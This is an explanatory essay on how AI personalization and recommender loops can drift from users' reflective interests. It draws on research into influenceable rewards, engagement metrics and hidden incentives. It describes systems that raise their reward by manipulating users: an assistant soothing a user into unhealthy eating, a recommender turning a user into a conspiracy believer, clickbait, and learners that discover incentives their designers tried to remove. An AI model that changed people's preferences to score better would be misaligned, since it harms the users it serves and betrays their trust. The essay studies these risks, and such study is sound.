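# How continual personalization can drift from a user's long-term interests

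## What a personalization loop is and what counts as drift

Personalization means fitting a digital service to each user. A video feed ranks clips by what a viewer has already watched, a fitness app times its reminders by when earlier ones worked, and an AI assistant keeps notes on its user to draw on in later answers. Many such services run a personalization loop, a continuing cycle in which the system acts, the user responds, and the system adjusts to that user before acting again. Drift is a growing gap between what the system delivers and what the user would endorse on reflection. It can occur even as the service fits the user's responses better every week, because those responses mostly reflect what pleases the user at the moment.

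Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her new one.

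Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises it more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The best strategy is then to soothe her. Alice settles into unhealthy eating without guilt and is truly satisfied in the end, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified. Alice is invented, so her story is not evidence that any product behaves this way, but it is useful because it separates things that are mixed together in usage data.

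### The loop, step by step

With Alice as the user, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Alice is in some state of mind that the system cannot observe. Carroll and colleagues call it her cognitive state and include in it anything that affects how she evaluates the assistant's actions: preferences, beliefs, emotions.
2. Part of that state shows in a signal, such as a click, an order, a star rating, a curt reply or an evening of silence.
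3. The system combines the signal with her stored history and updates its estimate of her. The estimate may be a row of numbers, a written note that she likes burgers, or a change in the weights (the internal numbers) of a model that serves only her.
4. The system uses the estimate to pick its next action: it refuses, orders the burger, suggests a salad, or sends a reminder at six o'clock.
5. The action changes Alice's situation and perhaps Alice herself. She has eaten the burger, and the assistant has told her that one burger does no harm. Her next signal comes from this new state.

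A company's servers record the signal, the estimate and the action, but not Alice's state of mind or the action's effect on it. The company can therefore run a loop for years and know little about what the loop does to people.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, reduce the loop to two short rules. Write $V$ for the user's values and $M$ for the assistant's estimate of them. At each step the estimate moves part of the way toward the user:

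$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the assistant personalizes. The other rule adds $\alpha\,(M(t) - V(t))$ to the user's values, so regular use pulls those values toward the assistant's picture of the user. Because that picture averages over the past, it lags behind users who are changing and pulls them back toward their earlier values.

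Suppose Alice has moved from 0 to 1 on some scale while the estimate is still at 0, and ignore the other forces in the model (friends, random exploration, lessons from the environment). The estimate rises and Alice moves back until they meet at $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$. If the estimate adapts (at rate $\lambda$) as fast as it pulls her back (at rate $\alpha$), she loses half of her change. If it adapts four times as fast as it pulls, she keeps 80 percent. In both cases the estimate ends up matching her exactly, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal the loss. The pull is an assumption of the model, though, and only studies of real users can show whether it exists and how strong it is.

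A personalization loop needs an estimate specific to one user. Much of what companies call learning from users doesn't involve one. Companies gather ratings from many people, train one model on all the ratings, and give everyone the same model. Alice's thumbs-up then has almost no effect on what she gets tomorrow. It may contribute to a fault that all users encounter, such as sycophancy (an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice), but the system isn't tracking her in particular. Real products often combine the two approaches. For example, a feed can learn from the whole population how people with a certain history behave, then apply that to Alice's history. The distinction still matters for evidence, because an experiment on a shared model doesn't show what happens when an estimate adapts to one person for a year.

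Personalization loops now run in products that take actions as well as answer questions. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Meta's personal agent, Muse, can turn a goal into a yearlong exercise plan and then advance the work on its own. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) that its Dots assistants "learn what matters to you."

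### Some terms from machine learning

A reward is a number that scores how well a step went, and developers train a system to maximize its total reward. Carroll and colleagues note that in recommender systems, the reward for a step is generally the engagement at that step, such as a click. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it knows at that moment.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. These methods can count rewards over many steps, so they may favor an action that brings little reward now if it leads to situations with higher rewards later, including situations where the user has changed. A bandit is a simpler learner that picks one option from a menu, observes the reward for that option alone, and balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. A standard bandit ignores any effect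 its current choice has on the user later.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on that prediction. People judge the answers after reading them, usually long before anyone could know whether the advice was good.

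### What it means to want something

Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, viewing time, session length and return visits. Treating it as a measure of what a user wants relies on revealed preference, meaning what an observer infers that a person wants from what the person does. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest rule of this type: if a person chose X from a set that also contained Y, they rank X at least as high as Y. By this rule, if Alice orders fries when she could have had a salad, she ranks fries at least as high as salad. A personalization loop complicates this inference because the system making it may also have chosen the options.

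A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Alice's request that the assistant refuse her and her later request for fast food are both stated preferences, so what she says does not determine which request to honor.

We need another concept to say that one of these requests may represent what she wants better than the other, and philosophers have worked on this for decades. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have or lack some desire. He gave special weight to second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He described two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it every time, while the other never asks himself whether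 he wants to be moved by the craving. Their purchase records could be identical, because purchases show only which desire each man acted on.

Alice's original request has the same form as the struggling addict's volition, because she expects to want fast food but does not want to act on that desire. Meta-preference is a broader term for any preference about one's own preferences, including how they may be changed and by whom. If Alice would let her doctor talk her out of a diet but would object to her assistant doing so, she has a meta-preference that cannot be inferred from how many burgers she eats.

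A person's higher-order desire may not be her true one. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College include the questions of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why anyone should stop at the second order. If someone wishes she didn't want to rest because she has absorbed a punishing idea of how much she ought to work, her tiredness is a better guide than that wish.

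Peter Railton's test relies on information instead of rank. In "Moral Realism" (1986; reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton 2003), he imagines a version of a person who fully knows their own constitution, history and circumstances, and has no limits on reasoning or imagination. A person's good is roughly what this informed self would want the actual self to want, if it had to take the actual self's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk, but doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, and "Lonnie-Plus", who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed self has to consider the actual self's situation because the two can need different things. For example, a fully informed Alice has no use for a second medical opinion, but she would want the real Alice to get one.

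A reflective preference is what a person would want after informed, unhurried thought, including thought about past choices. It is a more modest idea that real people can at least approach, but it remains hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances. Drift is a gap between what the system delivers and a reflective preference, so anyone measuring it has to use a stand-in, such as a goal the user set in advance or a rating of regret a week later, and argue that the stand-in is a good one.

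### Misreading, influence and lock-in

Suppose that in January, Alice's reflective preference is to eat well, and the assistant orders her salads. By June, it is ordering her burgers five nights a week, and she rates every one five stars. Has anything gone wrong, and if so, what?

Alice may not have changed. She may be accepting burgers at nine in the evening because she is tired, while the system treats those choices as her general taste. This is misreading, and a better estimate of her taste would fix it.

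The system can also change the user. Suppose an assistant spends five months telling a user not to worry, and she stops worrying. A better estimate of the user would not fix this, because the current one may already correctly describe the person the system helped to produce. Whether a system is likely to do this depends on its objective, and Carroll and colleagues have a formal model of when changing the user helps a system meet its objective.

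The opposite problem is lock-in, where the system holds a user to preferences they have outgrown or would have outgrown. For example, Alice might recover and decide, after talking to her doctor, that a burger on Fridays is fine, while the assistant keeps refusing. Carroll and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn a personal reward from Charlie's current preferences, then train the chatbot to maximize that fixed reward over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. New data may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has kept from changing may express the same ones again.

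These failures can overlap or lead to one another. If the system misreads Alice and keeps giving her burgers, months of burgers may change what she likes. In the two-rule model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that pulls its user back toward an old self is both changing the user and locking them in. The distinction still matters because a fix for one failure can make another worse. Giving more weight to recent behavior reduces lock-in, but it also makes the system quicker to mistake a bad week for a new taste. Strictly following Alice's first instruction keeps the system from soothing her into abandoning it, but will cause problems when she has good reason to withdraw it.

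### Why a changed preference is not yet a harm

A preference shift is any change in what the user wants, whatever its cause and whether good or bad. Tastes ordinarily change with age, habit, hunger and company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-restraint would be hard to make sense of if wants never changed. Some economists disagree. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is stable taste responding to new information, prices and income. If Alice comes to believe that fast food is safer than she had thought, it is debatable whether her preferences changed or only her beliefs, but a system that gave her a false belief would have wronged her either way.

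Some services exist to change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of moral education, which sets out to shape desire, and public health, which treats wants such as the craving to smoke as legitimate targets for intervention. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the system. A therapy chatbot that left Charlie's wants unchanged might well have failed him.

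So we can't tell a good shift from a bad one by its size. A more promising test is whether the person would endorse both the new preference and the way it came about if they knew the facts. This test can still fail, because Alice, once soothed, may endorse everything that happened to her, and people disagree about whether the earlier or the later Alice has the authority to judge.

Railton's account suggests checking whether an assistant helps or hinders the process by which people's wants move toward their interests. He thinks this happens partly through unreflective trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He happens on a bottle of 7-Up, feels better, and after a few more trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton warns that this process is unreliable, and that people can live a normal life without ever discovering some of their most fundamental interests,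 because they may never have the experiences that would have corrected their wants. A personal assistant could speed up the process by telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated, or hinder it by continuing to bring him milk and reassuring him each time about why his stomach still hurts.

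## Why behavior is a poor guide to what users want

Developers who mean Lonnie no harm could still build an assistant that keeps bringing him milk, if they take what he drinks as a sign of what he wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the same mistake with a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping that someone will move the bowl.

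Their paper models this mathematically, using a content platform whose company wants only to make its users happy. The company still fails because it can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit. If the model is right, removing the profit motive would not by itself fix feeds. Field studies also find that how much people use platforms differs from how much they want to, and the model offers one explanation of how this could happen on a well-meaning platform.

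### Two systems and four numbers

Suppose Alice opens a video feed. The model splits her decision-making into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the clip she has just seen, while System 2 looks ahead to the rest of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow these names from psychology but use them only as labels for the two roles.

Four numbers describe her visit:

- $p$ is the probability that a clip appeals to system 1. When one does, Alice goes on to the next clip without considering whether to leave. The paper's word for this is moreishness.
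- $q$ is the probability, after each clip, that system 2 still has something to gain from another. This is the content's span.
- $v$ is the average value of a clip to system 2 while it is still gaining.
- $W$ is what Alice could have got from the same time elsewhere, so every clip costs her $W$.

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and Alice takes into account that she will watch some clips on impulse.

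Her visit has two phases. In the first, she is getting something out of it. If the chance of being done after each clip is one in five, this phase lasts five clips on average, and in general it lasts $1/(1-q)$ clips, each with a net gain of $v-W$. In the second phase she has had enough, but she can leave only when a clip fails to appeal to system 1. This may happen at once. On average she watches $p/(1-p)$ more clips, which give her nothing and cost $W$ each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$:

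$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, Alice stays away and both quantities are zero.

When $p$ is zero, the second phase disappears. For a given $v$, longer sessions then mean Alice is happier, and the company can safely rely on revealed preference. This stops being safe when $p$ is positive. The model has no habit formation or preference shift, so everything that goes wrong in it comes from the company misreading Alice's behavior.

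### Two ways to reach nine clips

Let $v=2$ and $W=1$, and consider four versions of the feed.

| Version of the feed | $p$ | $q$ | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 if she came | 9 if she came | 0 (14 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

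Suppose the company's engineers run an A/B test, showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from six clips to nine, so they are equally good by that measure. But one cuts the value of Alice's visit from 4 to 1, while the other raises it to 7.

Suppose the engineers keep raising $p$ by making the clips more moreish. At $p=5/6$ the session averages ten clips and its net value to Alice is zero. If $p$ goes any higher, she stops coming. Engagement therefore climbs steadily from six clips to ten and then drops to zero, with no earlier decline to warn the engineers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only $p$, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. They also try a version in which clips lose value steadily over a session, instead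 of losing it all at a random point. Session length then rises in stretches, with a sudden drop each time the user becomes unwilling to stay for as many clips as before.

Real users probably don't quit all at once. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the model for making visits all or nothing, when a dissatisfied person might just come less often. Less frequent visits would give the company some warning if it tracked how often people return as well as how long they stay.

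### Chips and salad

Moreish content can be worth keeping, because a clip that is hard to stop watching may also be a better clip. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.8 and, as $p$ rises from zero, $v$ rises from 2 by the same amount. The net value of a visit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 when $p$ is near 0.55, then falls to zero just above $p=0.9$. Session length increases the whole way, so it doesn't show when net value starts to fall.

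Whether the most engaging content is also best for the user depends on which combinations of moreishness, span and value are available. Kleinberg and colleagues call this range the content manifold, and compare some manifolds to junk food and others to salad. They prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both.

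The second possibility doesn't require an impulsive self. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose a clear video is worth 6 and settles the question immediately, so $q=0$ and the net value is 5. If a series of muddled videos worth 1.5 each replaces it, with $q=0.8$, the user watches five videos and gets a net value of 2.5. Engagement rises fivefold and net value halves, even with $p=0$.

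There is a safe case too. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement does nearly as well as maximizing the user's net value. More exactly, suppose $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and every kind of content has an average value within $\beta$ of some $v_0$. Then the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, $v_0=2$ and a six-clip session, that is about 0.7 out of a net value of roughly 6. But a company can't find out from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions.

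Giving Alice a menu doesn't necessarily help. In an extension of the model, she scans several thumbnails and takes the first one that appeals to system 1. She uses system 2 to compare them only if none does. If each thumbnail has a 10 percent chance of catching her, the chance that at least one of ten will is 65 percent. A longer menu contains better options but makes her less likely to choose among them deliberately. The menu that maximizes engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for her, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it is shorter.

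### What a little extra data could reveal

The simplest way to tell apart the two feeds that both produce nine-clip sessions is to ask Alice how much she wants to watch. In the model, she would say five clips for the moreish feed and eight for the other. The gap between her answer and the nine clips she watches indicates how large $p$ is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this gap a target, since it is zero for anyone who never visits.

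The company could also ask people how satisfied they are after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. For the moreish feed, the expected net value is 1 however long the session was, because a longer session contains more wanted clips and more unwanted ones, and with these numbers their values cancel. For the feed with the longer span, the expected net value is 1 after one clip, about 6.5 after nine and about 17 after twenty. In general, among long sessions, satisfaction rises with length if $q$ is greater than $p$ and falls if $p$ is greater than $q$.

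These surveys can be small, because they are meant to find out what kind of content the platform has. The platform can then rely mostly on engagement data where those data are trustworthy. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) extends this idea to groups of users and items, so that a pattern of regret found in a sample can guide recommendations to similar people who never answered a survey. Surveys can't replace observing behavior, though, because people often cannot explain their own preferences, as *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) points out.

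The company already has some data that can help distinguish the two changes. Suppose users differ in $W$, the value of their time elsewhere. Before either change, everyone whose $W$ is below 1.67 visits. The moreish change lowers that cutoff to 1.11, so fewer people visit, while the change in span raises it to 1.78, so more people visit. Those who still come stay for nine clips in both cases.

Design changes can also help distinguish impulse from what users want. A break reminder mostly ends sessions that people were continuing only on impulse. If autoplay makes people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference depends on an assumption about how autoplay affects people, which the viewing data cannot provide.

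Agarwal and colleagues developed the idea of using return visits by modeling them as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. In their model, an enjoyable but useless session has an impulsive effect, raising the chance of a return for a short time, while a useful session raises it for longer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough visits make it possible to separate the two effects. In simulations, the method worked well when the impulsive effect faded four times as fast as the useful one. When both faded at the same rate, it failed to separate the user's impulsive tastes from their tastes for what is useful.

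That failure matters because a lasting bad habit would look like lasting value, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. Their proof also assumes that what a user sees does not depend on when earlier visits occurred, which is unlikely to hold for a feed that updates after every visit. The simulation that varied the fading rates used about a million sessions for one simulated user. The method is promising for comparing types of content across many people, but it is still far from showing what one person wants.

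Ratings are another possible guide to what users want. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people give more weight to an item's lasting value (its enrichment) when they rate it than when they choose it. If so, ratings and choices together can separate enrichment from temptation. In their simulations, recommendations based on these estimates beat the alternatives. They also tested the method on MovieLens, a large collection of real movie ratings. MovieLens doesn't record what each person was offered, so they simulated the choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The test shows that the method can work if people rate reflectively, but it didn't check whether they do.

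Users might also skip tempting clips on purpose to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyzes this strategy as a game.

### Is system 2 the real Alice?

The formula for net value counts only what system 2 cares about. System 1's enjoyment affects only how long Alice stays. If she laughs at four clips she hadn't planned to watch, the laughter counts as 0 and the lost time as −4. But it isn't clear why system 2 alone should determine what her evening was worth. Impulsive fun is good too, and the deliberate self can be wrong, like the woman in the previous section who wished she didn't want to rest.

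Some economists take this objection further. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that welfare analysis should not presuppose that people have "true preferences". He thinks we probably combine the many aspects of our experience into an overall judgment only when we need one, such as when we make a choice or are asked about our well-being. Thoma (2021) discusses a related critique by the economist Robert Sugden, who objects to the idea that each of us has an inner rational agent whose hidden preferences economists could recover. On either view, Alice may not have an already-formed preference for a better algorithm to find.

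Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the actual ones. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They don't want to eliminate impulse, however. In their example, a smart pantry restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner used to keep a few small bags of Doritos in the house, as a compromise between wanting them and wanting to fit into old clothes, and the pantry undermines the compromise by ordering large bags. Kleinberg and Mullainathan object to the large bags, not the small ones, and add that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones.

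A good way to test the objection is to put impulsive pleasure into the formula. Let each unwanted clip give Alice enjoyment worth $c$. The net value becomes

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{p\,(W-c)}{1-p}.$$

With $W=1$, raising $p$ still hurts her whenever $c$ is less than 1, that is, when the fun is worth less than what she would have done instead. The moreish feed would be as good for her as the one with the longer span only if $c$ were 2, which would make an unwanted clip worth as much as a wanted one.

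When $c$ equals $v$, the expression reduces to $(v-W)\,E[T]$, so for a given $v$, session length is the right thing to maximize. A company that maximizes session length is therefore making its own, rather extreme value judgment that a clip Alice wishes she had skipped does her as much good as one she came for. This seems to be the best reply to the objection, because no position is neutral, and giving impulsive choices full credit needs at least as much defense as giving them none.

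Nor does the fact that she kept watching settle the matter. When system 1 is in control, Alice never considers leaving, so her staying isn't a choice that could reveal a preference. (This is built into the model, of course. A real person who keeps scrolling may have considered leaving and decided against it.)

Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between an engagement-based recommender and one that serves their deliberate goals. They expect that users would always pick the second, because they would be thinking about those goals when they chose. For the same reason, the choice would not be impartial, since a user asked halfway through a binge might answer differently.

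It may be possible to avoid ranking the selves. Rasmusen (2012) models one person as three selves at different times and shows that suppressing a vice, combined with a transfer from a future self to the present one, can leave at least one self better off and none worse off. The argument assumes that the person cannot borrow against future income. A feed can't transfer money from tomorrow's Alice to tonight's, but it can offer her something nearly as fun and more worthwhile. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose works somewhat like this. It might suggest *MythBusters*, a popular science show, to someone who would otherwise gamble online, because that person would choose gambling over an informational video on language models. One of the researchers learned the risk of choosing something only because it is worthy after ordering a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returning it unwatched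 four months later.

Engagement can be a poor guide even without a divided self. The muddled tutorials waste the user's time even when $p$ is zero. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models differences between users, most of whom prefer popular content while a minority prefer niche content. Optimizing engagement can cause large losses in that model too.

For moreish content, the objection does change how bad the outcome looks. If impulsive clips are worth nothing to Alice, the value she gets falls by 3 when $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8. If she is tired, enjoys them, and $c$ is 0.9, it falls by 0.3, even though she watches nine clips in both cases.

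## When a system gains by changing what the user wants

Kleinberg and colleagues kept Alice's tastes fixed, so the company in their model could fail her only by misjudging them. But if a feed can change her tastes, and she would click more with slightly different ones, a system trained to collect clicks may score best by changing them. Carroll and colleagues worked out mathematically when a system gains from this strategy, and earlier experiments with simulated users showed that ordinary learning methods can find it.

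### Putting the user inside the model

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic-reward MDP:

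$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the user can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which gives the score that the user would assign to any action while in that state. The transition function now covers the user as well as the world:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The current situation, the user's current cognitive state and the system's action determine how likely each next situation and each next cognitive state is. The system's actions can therefore change the standard by which the user judges them.

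$\theta$ can change even when the user's preferences don't. Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be whatever the best available method would learn if applied to the user at that moment, and current methods don't separate tastes from moods, appetites and false beliefs. If Alice turns down a burger because she has just eaten one, her $\theta$ may have changed even though she likes burgers as much as before.

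To say that a system influenced Alice, we need to know what would have happened to her otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy $\pi$ with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. The system influences her if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state might take:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

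The optimization horizon $H$ is the number of future steps over which the system optimizes reward. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the user. If even one optimal policy does not, there is no incentive.

This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. If a system were rewarded only for acting randomly, and random content happened to shift people's tastes, its objective would create an influence incentive even though the shift did not increase its reward. Some earlier definitions counted only influence that helps increase the reward.

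Doing nothing can also be hard to define, because a feed has to show something, whereas an assistant can stay silent. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat the content an upvote-based site would show as the "do nothing" option, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can push one at him or do nothing. A push makes him a believer for the next step, and doing nothing turns him back into a skeptic. As a skeptic, Bob scores a push at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a believer, he scores a push at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

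| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always pushes | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, pushing earns $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so pushing scores higher whenever $H$ is more than two steps. Many systems have no fixed cutoff and instead multiply each later reward by another factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1. Under this rule, with Bob's scores, pushing beats doing nothing whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

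The result depends on whose scores the system adds up. Here it maximizes what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

The subscript on $R$ changes from term to term because Bob judges each step as the person he is at that step. If the skeptic judged every step, each push would score −100 and the system would not push him. Under real-time reward, the skeptic judges only the first step and the believer judges the rest, even though it seems reasonable to let Bob judge each moment as he lives it.

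Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly the same thing. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, and training maximizes the total number of clicks. The match requires, among other things, that a user's recorded behavior reveal their cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same ways. Clicks also measure satisfaction badly, as the potato chip example showed.

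Even if Bob really gets 100 points of satisfaction from each later push, concluding that converting him is good for him requires assuming that we can add up satisfaction from different times and that a point means the same to the skeptic as to the believer. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob can't settle the matter by adjusting his scores, either. The skeptic could report a stronger dislike until conversion no longer raised the total, but the believer could then raise his own scores, and this could go on forever.

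Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which the system's influence is harder to defend. In one cognitive state, the user gives the system 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. In the other, the scores are 25 and 20. In both states, the user would rather the system did nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving the user into the second state, where both actions score higher.

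An influence incentive doesn't always lead to harm. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has some energy, she is glad of nudges and scores them at +100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her. No rule that uses only the scores can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives, including one that sticks to the user's initial preferences, and find problems with all of them.

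### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues extends the reasoning about Bob to a class of finite problems that involve no chance. In these problems, the user has exactly two cognitive states and starts in the first. Only a particular action, taken in a situation the system can reach, moves the user to the second state, and the move is permanent.

Some policy may earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed user than any policy can earn while leaving the user unchanged. If so, every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the user.

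The proof works because the system's loss from changing the user is limited, while its gain keeps growing. Suppose a feed gets 0.30 clicks per item from Alice as she is, and could get 0.35 if she became a fan of celebrity gossip. Suppose it also loses 40 clicks while converting her, because she ignores most of the gossip at first. Once she is a fan, the feed makes up that loss over the next 800 items, and its net gain grows with each item after that.

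The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he becomes a skeptic again when the pushing stops. It also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, or whether a real learner would find the winning policy. It applies to good changes as much as bad ones. For example, a reading tutor could meet the condition if its pupil came to enjoy harder books and then read more of them.

### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

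An obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon, which helps in two ways. First, it rules out influence that takes many steps. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, a system trained on episodes of ten never reaches the reward for doing so. Second, it removes the incentive for influence that works quickly but is rewarded late. One push converts Bob, but the system sees a net gain only from the third step, so a horizon of one or two steps gives it no reason to push him.

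But a longer horizon also makes the system account for delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user lose trust in later recommendations. Suppose an honest headline earns 2 and a misleading one earns 3, but a user who has just fallen for a misleading headline gives the next item 0. A system with a one-step horizon picks the misleading headline because it earns more right away. Over two steps, starting with the misleading headline earns 3 in total, while starting with an honest one earns at least 4. The short-horizon system therefore harms the user and also ends up with a lower total score.

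If there are only two steps, the best plan is an honest headline followed by a misleading one, for a total of 5, because no later loss of trust counts. But a system that makes a new two-step plan at every step never reaches the second step of any plan, so it stays honest.

According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and the company's test succeeded. They also warn that the same change could let a system discover how to addict its users, which a one-step system could not do. The incentive to influence users can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, the reward from a changed user falls by one point per step, as if a novelty were wearing off. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive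 at either.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time without planning, but the length of a session depends on what it shows later, so its predictions already reflect its later choices. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on sessions from the latest version and deploy the result, they carry out one round of a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds lead to the policy that produces the longest sessions. Prediction errors, changing audiences and filters that companies add afterwards may weaken this effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

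### Incentives that depend on the training method

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown in experiments that a training method can lengthen a horizon its designers meant to keep short. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a change in who uses a site or in what those users like. They call an incentive present if some behavior would raise the score, and hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there.

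One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, much like using a few recommendations to make a user more profitable in the future. The designers set the agent to count only immediate reward, so it should always defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates.

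The basic learner almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still counted only immediate reward. But a copy that tended to cooperate was often benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the copies were ranked, so it was more likely to survive. Large populations often failed the test. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without a population, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, and because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly experienced cooperating right after it had already cooperated.

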